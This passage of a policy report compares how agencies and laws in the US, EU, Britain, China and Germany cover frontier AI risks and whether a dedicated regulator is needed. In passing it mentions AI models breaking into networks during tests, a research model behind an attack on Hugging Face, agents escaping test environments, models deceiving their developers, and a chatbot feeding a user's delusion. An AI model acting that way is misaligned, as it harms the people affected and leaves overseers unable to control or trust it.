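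A few years earlier, the FTC had promised to "vigorously enforce" the same section against companies whose AI discriminates. Now it was using that section to attack a state law against AI discrimination. Politics explains the reversal better than the mandate does, but the mandate still required the agency to present its objection as a concern about misled consumers. That requirement gives the agency little basis for objecting to a model that honestly and accurately helps someone break into a hospital's network.

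### When does stretching work?

Existing powers work best when the risk appears in something the agency already approves or inspects, as it does in aviation. The agency then needs better tests, more expert staff, and perhaps clearer definitions. The same is true of much AI in banking and medicine, but rarely of frontier models before release, because no agency approves them.

Agencies can stretch their powers to collect information further than their powers to forbid. Officials can require a developer to report on training and internal use without proving that a model is dangerous, and reporting burdens the developer much less than losing a product. The information section of the Defense Production Act therefore looks like the American power, among those LawAI surveyed, that best fits loss of control and unreleased models, the two risks that outsiders find hardest to see. Reports from several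 developers could also reveal a pattern in small incidents. But an administration would have to choose to require these reports, and the next one could stop requiring them.

A power to forbid needs a closer match between the legal test and the danger. In June, Commerce had to apply a nationality test to a worry about what a model could do. An agency can still use such a power in an emergency if it explains its reasons, applies the same standard to every developer and gives companies some way to challenge the decision. Commerce did little of this. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both concluded that the government needs a lasting legal process for such decisions, and Rozenshtein thinks only Congress can provide one.

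## Would a dedicated AI body define risk more completely?

A new statute can place duties directly on frontier developers, which most older laws do not. But legislators still have to decide which risks the new body handles and when it may step in, which means writing another mandate. Some governments have created a body for AI or put an older agency in charge, and each has left some risks out.

### The EU AI Office

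The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. All providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

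The Act defines systemic risk by a model's most advanced capabilities and by how far the harm could spread. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition applies whether or not a bank, a patient or a phone call is involved, so it is much wider than any sector regulator's.

A 2025 code of practice lists the dangers in more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but have more discretion over any they find.

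That discretion matters for a model that agrees with people too readily. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that encourages one man's belief that his neighbours are poisoning his water does not fit that description well. A careful provider might still identify the problem as a public health risk, but others might not. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Office can challenge those criteria.

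### What can the Office enforce?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can send in independent experts and ask for a model's source code. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that the Office has opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers.

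These powers took effect about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

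In October, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. The Commission could reply that a company preparing commercial products is not doing research for its own sake. If the Commission lost that argument, the best-equipped regulator of frontier models would have little authority over them before release, when these accidents happened.

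### The sectors return

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave the Office more authority over finished products. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office alone now supervises an AI system if one company or corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok appears to qualify on both grounds, so one body could examine the model, the app and the version on X.

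The exceptions largely follow the boundaries of older agencies. They include medical devices and other regulated products, financial institutions, policing, border control and the courts. National authorities supervise AI systems in these areas instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. If a developer sold a diagnostic tool built on its own model, the Office would oversee the model and a national authority would oversee the tool. That division makes use of people who understand medical devices, but somebody still has to tell the Office when a fault in the tool comes from the model.

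The Omnibus also postponed the Act's main duties on high-risk systems. These duties will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

### Britain's institute and its change of name

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had no statutory remit, so ministers could narrow its work with an announcement.

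The change left biased hiring software to the equality and data protection regulators, which have legal powers over it but far less experience than the institute in testing models. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP criticised the change and asked the government to give safety and security equal importance. But the institute still works on technical safety, including loss of control, and reported such behaviour in its own tests in 2026.

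The institute has had some influence without legal powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, it has tested more than 30 models, and the government credits it with changes that developers made before release. Developers may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them. But the institute depends on developers for access, and it would receive no incident data under the reporting rules in a current bill, according to written evidence published by the UK Parliament. Such weakness is common abroad. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its results.

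### China's internet regulator

China put AI under an existing agency, the Cyberspace Administration, whose main work is controlling what people can publish and read online. In 2023, the agency and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that could incite subversion, separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. Providers must also guard against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment before launch.

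Officials turned those aims into tests in a 2024 technical standard. It listed 31 risks, most concerning political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or violations of people's rights. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. They also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, with a refusal rate of at least 95%.

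Such tests show whether a chatbot says forbidden things but are much less useful for finding out whether an agent will break out of a test environment. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, which leaves out much internal use.

A governance framework that Chinese officials published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is not legally binding, unlike the duties on content.

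### Germany's network regulator

Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, as its main supervisor under the AI Act. This has practical advantages because the agency already checks whether products on the market meet technical rules and is well known to businesses.

The German government's draft law proposed that an independent chamber inside the network agency supervise high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as policing, migration and justice. Germany's data protection authorities thought they should do this themselves, and argued that the proposal would weaken the protection of fundamental rights. The Act names data protection authorities for some of this work, though it leaves governments some choice.

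They stood to gain powers if they won, but their objection had merit. The Act gives any supervisor the same list of high-risk uses, yet staff who have spent years on radio equipment may investigate a police database differently from staff who handle privacy complaints. The choice of supervisor would have little effect on frontier models, which the AI Office in Brussels supervises.

### American states and a proposed federal board

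California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

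California's definition is precise about disasters, but the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to one person in each of a thousand towns, the total harm could be large without any incident reaching the threshold. The EU's wider wording could cover this kind of harm.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has experience demanding reports and examining firms' security, but it will have to learn about biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. If the new office's early work concentrates on hacking, the department's banking background may be one reason.

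A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy by AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the department that licenses therapists enforces the rule. The law protects some people whom medical device law does not cover, but it probably does not apply to a general chatbot whose provider does not offer therapy.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill proposes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A board with its own statute could act against a dangerous model without having to treat the problem as an export issue. Being part of Commerce might still influence the board's priorities, because the department also promotes American business. Like the other frontier AI bills before Congress, the bill had not become law by early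 December.

### What would a new British regulator cover?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new British regulator that could take AI systems off the market. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that every company in the supply chain would have duties during design, development and use. The committee also wants to ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control.

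Human rights are a broad basis for an AI law, since they include the right to life, which a pathogen or an attack on a hospital threatens. They apply more naturally to discrimination and surveillance, which the committee's report mostly deals with. A regulator with this mandate would have to decide when a model's ability to find software flaws becomes a human rights risk, before anyone has used it against a person.

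The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started from the dangers of advanced models and proposed a different set of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted laws for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The committee considers each insufficient alone. A duty to prevent harm could cover unfamiliar dangers, but developers would need to know how much prevention is enough.

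The table compares how the EU, California and the human rights committee's plan would deal with the frontier-model risks that fall between older mandates.

| Risk | EU AI Office | California's SB 53 | Human rights committee's regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Provider must assess and reduce it | Provider must publish how it manages the risk | Approval before release, if the risk to rights is high |
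| Offensive hacking | Provider must assess and reduce it | Covered if the harm could be catastrophic | Approval before release, if the risk to rights is high |
| Loss of control | A named risk, but authority over research models is disputed | Planning duty; reports for certain serious incidents | Ban on the most dangerous systems |
| Use inside the developer | Disputed before release | Regular assessments, but no power to stop the use | Duties during design and development |
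| Release of weights | Checks before release, but no way to recall copies | Published safety information, without approval | Approval before release, if the risk to rights is high |
| Interacting agents | Not one of the four named risks | Covered only if one incident could be catastrophic | Covered if it threatens human rights |
| Small incidents that add up | No duty to combine them | No duty to combine them | A single coordinator might notice them |

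The British column describes a proposal, so it looks tidier than a working agency would. Ministers have not committed to it. In a September letter to the business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Each national body would also depend on foreign developers' decisions. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether EU rules will influence models elsewhere. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers better paperwork. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, Britain and Australia may get some protection from the AI Office without having any say over which risks it examines.

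### Could the existing regulators coordinate instead?

Britain already has a body that coordinates regulators' work on digital issues. The competition authority, the ICO and Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined a year later. The Forum plans joint work, publishes joint statements and has run a service that gave companies a single informal answer to questions involving several regulators.

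If a provider's update made its model too agreeable, the FCA, Ofcom and the ICO could compare complaints about a savings adviser, a calling system and a chat app, and notice that all three had changed on the same night. This would be an improvement and would not require a new law. But the regulators might still miss the same problem in a clinic's symptom checker, because the medical device regulator is not a member of their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

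The Forum also has no statutory powers of its own. It cannot make a member open a case, override legal limits on sharing confidential information or order a provider to restore the old model. Its members can combine their existing powers, but none has power over a frontier model as such. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) listed an "existential" challenge among twelve that AI policy had to meet, and no Forum member has a mandate that clearly covers it.

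A new regulator would need something like the Forum anyway, since it would share cases with banks' supervisors, device regulators and the police.

### The case against a new body

A new body can settle disputes about responsibility, but it can also create them. Germany's authorities argued over who should supervise sensitive uses even though the AI Act had defined those uses. The regulator proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights would overlap with the equality commission on discrimination and with the ICO on profiling. Unless Parliament specified which one leads, companies could face two investigations, or each regulator could wait for the other to act.

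Expertise is scarce too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. By March 2026, 高 reports, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact, which was due in August 2025. A dedicated British regulator would compete with the AI Security Institute and the developers for the same few specialists. But Britain's existing regulators cannot each hire a team to test frontier models, so scarcity is also an argument for putting them in one place.

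A regulator that deals with only a few large companies also risks capture, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called this risk "real and growing", according to SCL. People already move between government and AI developers. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called it "a clear conflict of interest". A new AI regulator would recruit from the same small group of people, although ARIA itself does not regulate AI.

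The AI Office has a related problem because it belongs to the European Commission, which also negotiates with the US government and, as the Commission's *AI Act* shows, promotes investment in AI. An independent regulator would be more removed from both activities, but it would still need companies' help to understand their models.

Legislators could also fix the definition of risk too early. In 2020 an official review of AI in British public services concluded that the country did not need a new AI regulator, and concentrated on transparency and biased data (ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* quotes its findings). If ministers had created a regulator that year, they would probably have focused it on those concerns. Models that break into companies during tests would have been outside its mandate, and its staff might have been as slow to adapt as any other agency's.

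The EU has already had to expand its list of banned AI practices. The 2024 Act banned eight, none of which clearly covered tools for undressing people in photographs. Legislators added a ninth after the Grok scandal, and it took effect almost a year after the images spread. That is fairly quick for legislation but slow compared with the release of new models.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier risks that cross sectors. It describes a debate about whether to wait, because safety standards and knowledge of the risks are still immature. Ministers could hold interim powers. The human rights committee proposes putting broad principles in the statute and the details in codes that officials can update faster. This would reduce the danger of an outdated list, though it would give officials,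 and the companies that lobby them, more influence over what counts as a risk.

Parliament need not grant every power at the same time. A regulator needs a fairly settled account of which dangers justify a refusal before it can approve or ban models, but it needs much less to inspect them and collect incident reports. What it learns from that work could help Parliament write the later rules.
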